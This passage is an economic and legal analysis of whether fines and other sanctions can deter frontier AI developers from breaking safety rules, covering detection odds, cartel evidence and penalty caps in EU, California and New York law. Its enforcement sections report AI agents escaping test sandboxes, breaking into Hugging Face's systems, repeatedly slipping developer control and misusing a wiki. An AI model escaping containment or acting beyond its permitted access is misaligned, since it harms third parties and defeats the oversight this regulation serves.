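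Anthropic's share price remained unstable after trading began. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $81.91 on November 24, a fall of 27% (Faisal, *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*, 2026). Faisal's figure for the company's value on the first day, over $2 trillion, was "fully diluted", meaning it included shares the company may issue later. That may be why reports of its value that day differed. By December 4 the price was back up to $91.88 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026). A fixed fine based on the share price could be badly out of date within a week.

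These are good reasons to doubt the right-hand column of the table of sanctions, at least for violations that only bring a product to market sooner. They are weaker if developers are close to building AI that improves itself, since the short leads of the past may not be a good guide then. Fast followers also keep the race close, which is when a head start adds the most to a firm's chance of winning. Price competition may not help either, because it lowers the profits of firms that fall behind as well as those of the leader, and may leave them with little to lose.

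### The gain that the developer believes in

A developer acts on the gain it expects, even if its estimate is wrong. Suppose Firm A's leaders believe that skipping a test would raise their chance of winning by four points, when the true figure is two. They expect to gain $40 billion, so the sanction has to exceed $160 billion to deter them. If they also think the prize is twice as large as it is, the sanction has to exceed $320 billion. Underestimating the gain would make the firm easier to deter. A developer that did not expect transformative AI to succeed would have little reason to break a rule to build it first.

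There is reason to expect developers to overestimate these gains. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that overconfidence is common in the AI industry because it is young and has many venture-backed start-ups. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and would benefit if lawmakers agreed, but the argument is plausible because people who doubt that they can build transformative AI, or that it would be worth much, are less likely to found a company to do it.

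Trout also mentions the winner's curse in auctions. If several companies bid for an oil field and none knows how much oil it holds, the highest bidder is likely to be the one that most overestimated the amount. Frontier developers bid against each other for chips and researchers, and those that spend the most may be the ones that most overestimate the prize. A sanction based on the average investor's estimate could then fail to deter the developers at the front of the race.

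Overconfidence can also make a violation less attractive. If Firm A's leaders were already 95% sure of winning, breaking a rule could add at most five percentage points to their chances, and they might see no need to take the risk. It is more dangerous for them to believe that the race is close and that a shortcut will decide it.

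## The probability of being caught and sanctioned

The 25% sanction probability in the example of Firm A and Firm B depends on a series of steps, from detecting the breach to defending the penalty on appeal. Nagin's *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, similarly breaks the certainty of punishment into a series of probabilities, each conditional on the success of the earlier steps.

Multiplying the steps gives p. The odds in this table are invented, but none of them looks bad for the authority.

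| Step | Chance that it succeeds | Chance of getting this far | Sanction needed if every later step were certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An outsider detects the breach | 55% | 55% | $36 billion |
| The authority traces it to Firm A | 90% | 50% | $40 billion |
| The authority proves it | 80% | 40% | $51 billion |
| The authority imposes the full penalty | 75% | 30% | $67 billion |
| The courts uphold the penalty | 85% | 25% | $79 billion |

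Firm A escapes sanction three times in four, even though each step toward a sanction is more likely than not to succeed. Even if outsiders noticed every breach, p would rise only to 46%, and the sanction would still have to exceed $44 billion. If they noticed only one breach in twenty, p would fall to 2.3%, and the required sanction would be about $870 billion.

The fourth step often fails because the authority settles for less. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) point out in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that offenders settle only when settling leaves them better off than a trial would, so settlements weaken deterrence unless the state raises penalties to compensate.

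Some losses occur before any sanction is imposed. Nagin notes that people can lose their jobs and reputations because of an arrest, whatever a court later decides. Similarly, if news of an investigation cost Firm A $10 billion in lost customers, and there were a 50% chance of an investigation, the firm would expect to lose $5 billion before any fine. The fine would then have to exceed $60 billion, instead of $80 billion, to deter the firm.

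### Becker's case for high fines and rare detection

Catching offenders is expensive because the state must pay for inspectors, lawyers and courts. Fines cost society little because the state receives what the offender loses. Becker saw that a state can therefore save money by cutting p and raising s in proportion. The expected penalty stays the same, so a risk-neutral offender behaves as before. Taken to its limit, the argument favours a tiny chance of an enormous fine. Firm A would be indifferent between a 25% chance of losing $80 billion and a 1% chance of losing $2 trillion, and the state would need far fewer inspectors to carry out the second threat.

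Becker himself mentioned that this could fail if judges and juries refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. A higher fine would then lower the odds at the third step of the chain.

The more obvious problem is that fines have limits. An offender cannot pay more than it owns, and most laws set a maximum well below that. Polinsky and Shavell's version of the argument therefore sets the fine at the offender's entire wealth and funds detection only as far as the benefits justify the cost. Once the fine reaches its limit, the state can increase deterrence only by raising p. If the highest possible fine for Firm A were $50 billion, p would have to exceed 40% to deter it.

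Polinsky and Shavell also conclude that the state should tolerate some harmful violations to save on enforcement. This makes sense when the extra violators gain almost as much as the harm they cause, but not when a breach brings one company $20 billion and exposes everyone else to a catastrophe.

High fines can also encourage concealment. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that the highest possible fine is not necessarily best if offenders can spend money to avoid getting caught. Suppose Firm A can cut p from 25% to 15% by spending $1 billion on hiding a training run. With a $5 billion fine, hiding the run would reduce the expected penalty by only $0.5 billion, so the firm would not do it. With a $100 billion fine, hiding the run would reduce the expected penalty by $10 billion. If the firm could not hide the run, it would comply, because the expected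 penalty of $25 billion would exceed the $20 billion it gains from violating. If it can hide the run, the expected penalty and the cost of hiding total $16 billion, so it violates and comes out $4 billion ahead. The fine would have to exceed about $127 billion to deter it.

Langlais extended Malik's model and found that harsher enforcement can reduce arrests while the number of crimes rises. An authority whose caseload shrank after fines rose could easily mistake the decline for success.

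### False sanctions and the option to stay out

Authorities sometimes punish companies that have followed the rules. This is unfair, and it weakens deterrence because a company that might pay the fine anyway has less reason to comply. Deterrence depends on how much a violation adds to the chance of a sanction. If Firm A faces a 25% chance when it violates and a 5% chance when it complies, the difference is only 20 points, so the fine has to exceed $100 billion instead of $80 billion to deter it. Even if Firm A complied, it would then expect to lose $5 billion to mistaken fines.

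A company in that position might prefer to avoid the rules altogether, for example by moving abroad or refusing to join an international agreement. A simple model from 2026 includes this option. Each developer has three choices:

- It joins and follows the rules, which is worth V − C − p_honest × F. V is the value of membership, C is the cost of compliance, F is the fine, and p_honest is the chance of a mistaken sanction.
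- It joins and secretly cheats, which is worth V + G − H − p_cheat × F. G is the additional gain from cheating, H is the cost of hiding it, and p_cheat is the chance of a sanction for a cheat.
- It stays out, which is worth zero.

Following the rules beats cheating when

(p_cheat − p_honest) × F > G + C − H

The right-hand side is the gain from violation after the cost of hiding it. Joining honestly beats staying out when

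F < (V − C) / p_honest

The fine therefore has to be high enough to deter cheating and low enough that honest developers still join. With V = 0.48, C = 0.20, G = 0.35, H = 0.10, p_cheat = 50% and p_honest = 6%, any fine between 1.02 and 4.67 meets both conditions. These inputs are invented, so the range doesn't indicate how large a real fine should be, but the example shows how the range depends on p_cheat. As p_cheat falls, the lower limit rises and the upper limit stays the same, until the two meet when p_cheat is about 16%. Below that, no fine can make developers both join and comply.

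Whether this reply to Becker succeeds depends on where the mistakes come from. If false sanctions result from the same inspections that catch real cheats, halving the inspections halves the probabilities of both false and correct sanctions. The state can then double the fine without making honest membership less attractive on average. Polinsky and Shavell find that, for this reason, errors alone do not overturn the case for maximal fines on risk-neutral offenders.

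False accusations matter if companies dislike risk, since a small chance of wrongly losing everything would frighten an honest developer more than the average loss suggests. They also matter if someone counts the harm to the innocent. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models institutions, such as lenders, that check applicants' claims for fakes. An institution that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little checking, while a planner who cares about everyone prefers milder penalties and more checking. An AI regulator might be tempted to act like the institution if its budget is tight and the companies it wrongly accuses bear their own losses.

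### Certainty against severity

In the basic inequality, a 10% increase in p deters exactly as much as a 10% increase in s. Research on crime suggests that for people this is wrong. Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters, whereas the severity of what follows adds much less. He relies most on five studies of the threat of prison:

- In a randomised trial of ways to collect unpaid court fines, the threat of an imminent but short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay.
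- Under California's "three strikes" law, people who faced 25 years or more for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with only one strike.
- In Richmond, Virginia, much longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect on homicide.
- Two studies of young people who had just become old enough for the harsher adult courts found no convincing drop in offending. In one of them, young men thought their risk of jail for car theft had risen by 5.2 percentage points.

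Nagin attributes this to diminishing returns. Some punishment is necessary, but adding years to an already long sentence achieves little. Becker instead inferred that offenders who respond more to p than to s like risk, because they would rather face a small chance of a large loss than a large chance of a small one.

This evidence is about individuals and prison, so it does not apply directly to companies and fines. A young man may hardly think about the twentieth year of a sentence, but a company's finance department would take account of the difference between a $100 billion fine and a $200 billion one. Companies do, however, resemble individual offenders in acting on the probability of punishment they perceive rather than the actual one. Polinsky and Shavell warn that if offenders take a year to notice better enforcement, raising the probability from 10% to 15% may deter very little in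 the meantime. AI developers racing each other could do a lot in that year.

### How often authorities catch cartels

No one has measured the probability that a breach of AI safety rules will be sanctioned. The closest well-studied case is price fixing, which is also a secret and profitable offence committed by companies.

*Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) estimates that the chance of US authorities indicting a cartel in a given year was at most 13% to 17%. *Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) applies the same method to cartels convicted by the European Commission since 1969 and estimates 12.9% to 13.3%. Both estimates are based on how long the cartels lasted. If every cartel has the same chance of detection each year, the average time until detection is one divided by that chance, so an average duration of seven years implies a probability of about 14% a year.

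Other studies give similar figures. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) reports 10.7% for Spain from the same model. It also describes work by Ormosi, who used a technique ecologists use to count animals. From how often the Commission caught companies it had caught before, Ormosi found that the annual probability of detection was mostly between 10% and 20%.

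The 13–17% estimates are upper limits on the chance of getting caught, because they come from data on how long cartels last. Those data measure the chance that a cartel ends for any reason, including members cheating each other or the market changing. Harrington admits that his own earlier work mistook this for the chance of getting caught. A less serious problem is that researchers can study only the cartels that someone discovered. *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* (Harrington and Wei, 2017) found that this distorts estimates of how long cartels last less than many economists had assumed.

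The difference can be very large. Suppose 15% of cartels end each year, either because they collapse or because the authorities find them. If none ever collapses, the authorities eventually catch them all. But if 12% collapse each year and the authorities find only 3.4%, the ones they find last just as long on average, and about 77% of all cartels are never found. AAI (2014), an American antitrust group, estimated that authorities catch and convict cartels no more than 25% of the time. Harrington and Wei conclude that the duration studies provide no basis for any such figure, though it may be true.

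An annual rate is also hard to apply to a short violation. A cartel that runs for six years at 15% a year has a 62% chance of detection. A secret training run that takes four months has a 5% chance at the same rate, and deterring Firm A would then take a fine of about $380 billion. The 5% estimate is somewhat too low, because the model, the computer logs and the employees' memories remain after the run ends. Even so, the assumed 25% looks high for a violation that a developer can finish quickly and in secret.

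### What outsiders can see

Some violations of AI safety rules are much easier to detect than others. Anyone can check whether a company has published a document, but almost no one outside the company can check what happened on its computers.

| Violation | What outsiders can see | What only the developer or an insider can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failing to publish a required safety framework | The document is missing | Little or nothing |
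| Exceeding a compute threshold | Large data centres, their power supply and chip purchases | How much computation went into one model |
| Training in secret | The same buildings and chips | That the training run took place |
| Ignoring its own safety framework | How the model behaves after release | Which tests staff ran, and what they found |
| Concealing an incident | Any effects outside the company | What happened inside, and when managers knew |

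The most dangerous violations are mostly in the lower rows. The public knows the details of how an unreleased OpenAI model got around its sandbox in 2026 because OpenAI disclosed them. A developer that chose not to disclose a similar episode could probably have kept most of it secret.

Secret cartels are also hard to detect, and insiders often expose them. *Detecting Cartels* (2005) describes how an employee of Archer Daniels Midland, a food company, exposed a cartel in the animal-feed additive lysine. He became an informant in exchange for immunity, and the FBI filmed the cartel's meetings. The chemical company Clariant reported another cartel after finding evidence of price fixing in a business it had bought from Hoechst. Training a frontier model involves many engineers and often an outside cloud provider, any of whom might report a violation. That possibility may raise the probability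 of being caught more than any inspection of buildings from outside.

An authority that can inspect companies still has to choose where to look, and it does better if it keeps checking companies that seem safe. An inspector who leaves a company alone because recent inspections found nothing has no way to notice when that company becomes dangerous. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) shows that such an inspector therefore performs no better in the long run than one who ignores past data. The extra checking also deters violations, but this benefit disappears if companies have the same data and can work out when the inspector is likely to look elsewhere. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so each would probably know quite well how closely the authority was watching it.

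Paying regulators only for catching violations can also weaken detection. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that governments license to oversee AI companies. Some companies in the model behave safely only when they see that their regulator has invested in good detection. If regulators are paid only for catching violations, a good regulator deters companies from committing them, has none left to catch, and stops investing. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss a violation they should have found.

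### Leniency for developers that report themselves

A state can also get information from the violator. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an offender faces a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine, or an expected fine of $100. If the fine for people who confess is $99, offenders will confess, and people are deterred almost as much as before. The state saves the cost of an investigation and can act sooner to limit the harm, which would be especially valuable if someone had stolen a dangerous model.

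For Firm A, suppose the ordinary fine is $100 billion and p is 25%, so the expected penalty is $25 billion. A reduced fine of $24 billion for confessing would be slightly better for the firm, and would still exceed its $20 billion gain. But Firm A will confess only if it believes p is that high. If it has hidden a training run so well that p is really 5%, it expects to lose $5 billion by staying silent and will not pay $24 billion to confess. Leniency is therefore least useful for exposing well-hidden violations, which the authority most needs help to find.

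Leniency has a stronger effect on cartels in theory, because each member has to worry that another will confess first. Since 1993 the United States has given almost automatic immunity to the first member that comes forward, if the authorities do not already know of its involvement. Before then, only about one company a year applied. The evidence is mixed. García-Verdugo and colleagues cite research by Park and co-authors that found leniency made sanctions more likely. But in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow examined more than 500 cartels that the United States prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found that the stronger amnesty policy had no significant effect on when cartels broke up. In a model by Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013), higher fines lead cartels to put more effort into hiding, which can result in higher prices instead of fewer cartels, but only when a leniency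 programme exists.

A developer that breaks a rule alone has no partner who might report it. Full immunity for confessing would be a mistake, because Firm A could take its $20 billion advantage and then confess without penalty. Its own staff and suppliers could report it, so protecting and rewarding whistleblowers would work more like leniency does in a cartel.

Self-reporting also requires the company to know what it has done. Polinsky and Shavell cite work by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen on why a company may prefer not to find out. If discovering and reporting its employees' violations makes it liable, it has a reason not to monitor them. Suppose some of Firm A's engineers skipped a required test without telling their managers. An internal review would certainly uncover this, and the firm would then have to report it and pay $1 billion. If the firm does not look, there is a 5% chance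 that the authority proves the breach and imposes a $10 billion penalty, for an average cost of $0.5 billion. Not looking therefore costs the firm half as much on average, even though reporting cuts the penalty by 90%.

Similarly, a developer that never tests for dangerous capabilities has no alarming results to report. The authority could lower the fine for reported breaches below $0.5 billion, though this would weaken deterrence for managers who knew about the breach all along. A better remedy is probably a separate duty to run the tests and keep the records, with its own penalty. It is much easier for an inspector to establish that a test never took place than to establish what it would have found.

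## Penalty caps in current AI law and the first enforcement cases

However good an authority is at catching violations, it cannot fine a developer more than the law allows. This highest possible fine is the law's sanction cap. If the cap is c, the largest gain that the law can deter is

g = p × c

A penalty cap would have to exceed $80 billion to deter Firm A's violation. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws for frontier developers, but the highest cap among them would limit Firm A's fine to $1.5 billion.

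### What each law allows

The EU has the highest cap. *Article 101* of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules for these models, gave false or incomplete answers to a request for information, refused access to a model that the Commission wanted to test, or ignored a request to reduce a risk. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

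California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents and make no false statements about their compliance. A developer is "frontier" if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and "large" if it and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). Only the state's Attorney General can sue.

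New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. It caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*.

Firm B has no revenue, so it is not a large developer in either state. It would still have to publish a basic report on each model and report serious incidents, but the penalty clauses apply only to large developers. New York's original law might well have covered it, because that version counted spending on computing instead of revenue. It applied to any developer that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and $100 million in total (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

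Congress has not passed a comparable law, but several bills are pending. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced one of them on September 24, 2026. It would create an AI Safety Board and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). By early October the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on it.

Another Warner bill sets a minimum fine instead. Developers would have to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency access to them at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) puts the fine for failing to comply at no less than $100,000 for each day the model stays available. A fine with no maximum could in theory outweigh any gain from noncompliance, but it would do little to deter a developer that expected to pay close to the minimum.

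The table turns each cap into the largest gain it can deter.

| | Highest fine for Firm A | Largest gain deterred at p = 25% | Highest fine for Firm B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | $375 million | €15 million |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $250,000 | none |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $250,000 | none |
| RAISE Act, each later violation | $3 million | $750,000 | none |
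| Schatz-Warner bill, one violation lasting a year | $91 million | $23 million | $91 million, if the bill covers it |
| Needed to deter the violation | above $80 billion | $20 billion | above $80 billion |

Under the EU cap, Firm A's expected penalty is $375 million, less than 2% of its gain. Each percentage point added to the firm's chance of winning is worth $10 billion, so the cap can deter only violations that raise that chance by less than 0.04 points. Even if every violation led to the full fine, the limit would be 0.15 points. Firm B's expected penalty is €3.75 million, or about 0.02% of its gain.

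The caps are better at deterring violations that only save money. If Firm A could save $50 million by skipping an evaluation, the EU's expected penalty would be more than enough to deter it. California's $1 million cap would be too low, even if the fine were certain. But $1 million may be enough to make a developer publish a document, because publishing costs little and anyone can see when the document is missing.

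Turnover is also a poor guide to what a frontier developer has at stake. Michael Parekh projects annual revenue of $81 billion for Anthropic. A cap of 3% of that would be $2.4 billion, less than 0.25% of investors' valuation of the company. The actual cap would be lower because it depends on the previous year's turnover, and Anthropic has been growing quickly.

### Counting violations and days

A cap on each violation does not limit the total fine. At $1 million per violation, California would have to prove 80,000 violations for the maximum fine to reach $80 billion. New York, under its own caps, would have to prove about 26,700. Neither state could plausibly prove that many if a violation means one missing document or one unreported incident. But SB 53's penalty clause does not define what counts as one violation, so a court would have to decide how many violations a single course of conduct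 contains.

With a daily penalty, the maximum fine grows for as long as the violation lasts. If Firm A trained a model in secret for 120 days, the Schatz-Warner bill would allow a fine of up to $30 million for one violation. To reach $80 billion, the government would have to prove either 2,667 simultaneous violations over those 120 days or a single violation lasting 876 years.

A daily fine is better at ending a violation than at preventing one. Once the government has proved the breach, the developer is almost certain to pay for each further day, so it can compare the daily fine with the daily gain. Firm A's daily gain is still far larger than the $250,000 fine, an amount it earns in revenue in less than three minutes. If the violation puts Firm A seven weeks ahead and is worth $20 billion, each day of that lead is worth about $400 million, or 1,600 times the daily fine.

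In the EU, a longer or more serious infringement can raise the fine, but only up to the 3% limit. Article 101 does not make clear whether several infringements could each bring a fine of up to 3%. Even if the Commission could fine Firm A the maximum for each of ten infringements, the fines would total $15 billion and the expected penalty would be $3.75 billion, less than a fifth of the gain.

### The first tests of California's law

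In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) describes the dispute in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May, OpenAI published the framework that the law requires, in which it committed to rating every new model from one to three on four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, all without publishing these ratings.

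OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it described the new framework as an explanation of how its existing practices fit the regulations. According to the Midas Project, the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI's defence seems weak on this point because SB 53 requires developers to follow the framework they publish under the law, but no court has ruled on the question.

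If each of the three releases is one violation, OpenAI could pay at most $3 million. If a court counted each of the four missing ratings for each release as a separate violation, the maximum would be $12 million. OpenAI would earn $12 million in about an hour and a half, based on Parekh's projection of about $70 billion a year.

In a more serious case in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state's view was that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

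The reason lies in the definition of a "critical safety incident", which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) sets out:

- Theft or tampering with a model, or loss of control of one, counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury.
- Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.
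- A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and only if it clearly increases the risk of catastrophe.

The Assembly committee's analysis also explains that legislators responded to opponents' concerns by narrowing some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm. This weakens deterrence much more than a low cap does, because a developer faces no fine for concealing an incident that the law does not require it to report. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, but it could have stayed silent without risking a fine under SB 53.

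Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that these did not trigger SB 53 either. OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or testing. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's broader 2024 bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

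### California's suit against OpenAI

California then turned to older, more general laws. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights shared by a whole community.

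Bonta alleges that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards when it tested models it knew to be dangerous, while assuring the public that it had them. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

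The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also asks for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money, and the surrender of any profits from the violations.

The $2,500 maximum applies to each violation, so the total depends on how the court counts them. If each of 80 incidents is one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum is $400,000. If the court instead counted one violation by each defendant for every Californian who had read a misleading assurance about safety, and 10 million people had read one, the maximum would be $50 billion. No court is likely to impose anything close to that. Still, a developer can predict its worst case much more easily under SB 53 than under the older law, so it may fear the older law more.

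In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, says the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support this point. Pusateri also cites the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July, and its stronger safeguards. But if OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, as the state alleges, similar accidents at other labs are a weak defence.

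In a newsletter on November 22, Bonta again accused OpenAI of putting growth and speed ahead of safety, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Public reports up to early December mention no ruling in the case.

### The EU's first requests for information

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with "systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable models, had to answer additional questions. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall") that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mostly ones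 not already in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission has not disclosed whether OpenAI or Anthropic received a request.

A request for information can raise the probability of a sanction, because the Commission can fine a provider for a false or incomplete answer without having to prove any other breach. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may help expose violations that only insiders can see. However, the fine for a false answer is capped at the same 3% of turnover. If Firm A could keep a $20 billion gain by lying, lying would be profitable even if the firm were certain to pay a $1.5 billion fine.

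The EU's duty to report incidents also seems broader than California's. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on a separate episode, in which its agents had misused a wiki in Graz, Austria. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when this report had arrived. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. No fine under Article 101 has been publicly reported, over this episode or anything else.

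### Why the caps are low

Politics partly explains the caps. SB 53 originally allowed fines of up to $10 million. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the cut to $1 million and the dropping of independent audits among several changes made to address opposition. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the amended bill. New York's caps began at $10 million and $30 million. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) mentions a report that Governor Kathy Hochul would have preferred a flat $1 million.

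These cuts hardly affect the decision to cheat in a race. At p = 25%, even a $30 million cap gives an expected penalty of $7.5 million, less than 0.04% of Firm A's gain. New York's other changes probably matter more. As Cooley explains, the amended law no longer requires a yearly independent audit, which would have made violations easier to detect. It also no longer prohibits developers from deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

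Proportionality is a better reason for low caps than lobbying. Most of the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act involve publishing documents and filing reports, and a fine of billions for a late report would be hard to defend. Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". That may be impossible for Firm A, because a fine would have to exceed 160% of its annual turnover to dissuade it.

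A cap is only the most that a court or regulator can impose. Under a $100 billion cap, a regulator could still fine a developer $10,000 for filing a form late, and the EU, California and New York already tie the fine to the seriousness of the violation. Proportionality therefore supports letting judges and regulators choose the amount, but it is a weak reason to stop them from imposing a large fine for a secret training run.

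Due process also matters because authorities make mistakes and a company should know what the law forbids before it faces a ruinous fine. Article 101 addresses this mainly through procedure. The Commission must show the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. SB 53 protects statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Larger fines would require at least this level of protection for companies. They would also give companies more reason to fight each case, which could lower p.

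Supporters of low caps also argue that heavy penalties would slow innovation. But a developer that follows the rules has little to fear from a high fine if the rules are clear and mistakes are rare. The argument is stronger when the duties are vague, and for start-ups, because investors might not fund a company that a single wrong decision could destroy.

SB 53 lets developers write many of their own rules. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune. A developer that regrets a promise can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If breaking a promise could cost $80 billion, a sensible developer would make only vague promises. Raising California's cap alone might therefore make the frameworks less useful.

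That problem would largely disappear if the government set the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders on September 16 asking for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to add stricter rules. A high cap makes more sense under standards like these, because a developer can't avoid the penalty by promising less.

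Congress might instead remove the state penalties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which Mills says would override state laws on AI development but leave states free to regulate its deployment and use. In July Obernolte also put forward the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. If Congress overrode the state laws without setting its own penalties, a developer could face even smaller fines than it does now.

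### Orders against models

These laws allow more than fines. In the EU, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents in September, Regnier mentioned recalls but said the Commission would use these powers only "in extreme cases". Cornelißen notes that the Commission usually holds talks with the provider first, and can make binding any commitments the provider offers.

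The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amended RAISE Act, bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs.

Some federal proposals go further. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a draft bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, allow developers to challenge that decision in court, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*).

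For a developer in a race, an order like this could cost much more than a fine. If withdrawing a model from Europe lowered Firm A's chance of winning by two percentage points, it would cost the firm $20 billion, or 13 times the EU's highest fine. If the chance of such an order were 25%, the order would have to lower the firm's chance of winning by more than eight points to deter a violation that raises it by two. The value of winning multiplies the gain and the loss equally, so a regulator would not have to know it to make this comparison.

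The regulator would still have to estimate how far an order would set the developer back, which is also difficult. Withdrawing a model from Europe would not stop Firm A from training its next one in the United States, and Firm B may have no product to withdraw.

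## Record fines against technology firms and what they changed

Regulators have hardly begun to punish AI companies for breaking safety rules, but they have fined technology companies for years under privacy, competition and consumer law. Critics often dismiss these fines as a cost of doing business, meaning that a company breaks the law, pays, keeps most of what it gained, and carries on. When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Facebook for $5 billion in 2019, one of its five commissioners, Rohit Chopra, objected that the company could pay out of its profits, according to Law & Crime. Google and Meta, which owns Facebook, have the longest records of large fines, and both build frontier models.

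### The largest cases

The largest penalty came on October 21, 2026, when a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for misleading people about privacy on Facebook (Associated Press, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). That is five times the penalty the FTC (2019) had called record-breaking.

The table compares the fine in each main case with the company's worldwide turnover in the same year, or in 2025 for the 2026 cases. The percentages are approximate. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU competition law for the largest platforms, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) is an EU law on how platforms handle content and advertising.

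| Year | Company and violation | Penalty | Turnover | Share of turnover | Outcome in court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Google: favouring its own shopping service (EU) | €2.42 billion | $111 billion | 2.5% | upheld in 2021 and 2024 |
| 2018 | Google: contracts with Android phone makers (EU) | €4.34 billion | $137 billion | 3.7% | cut to €4.13 billion in 2022 |
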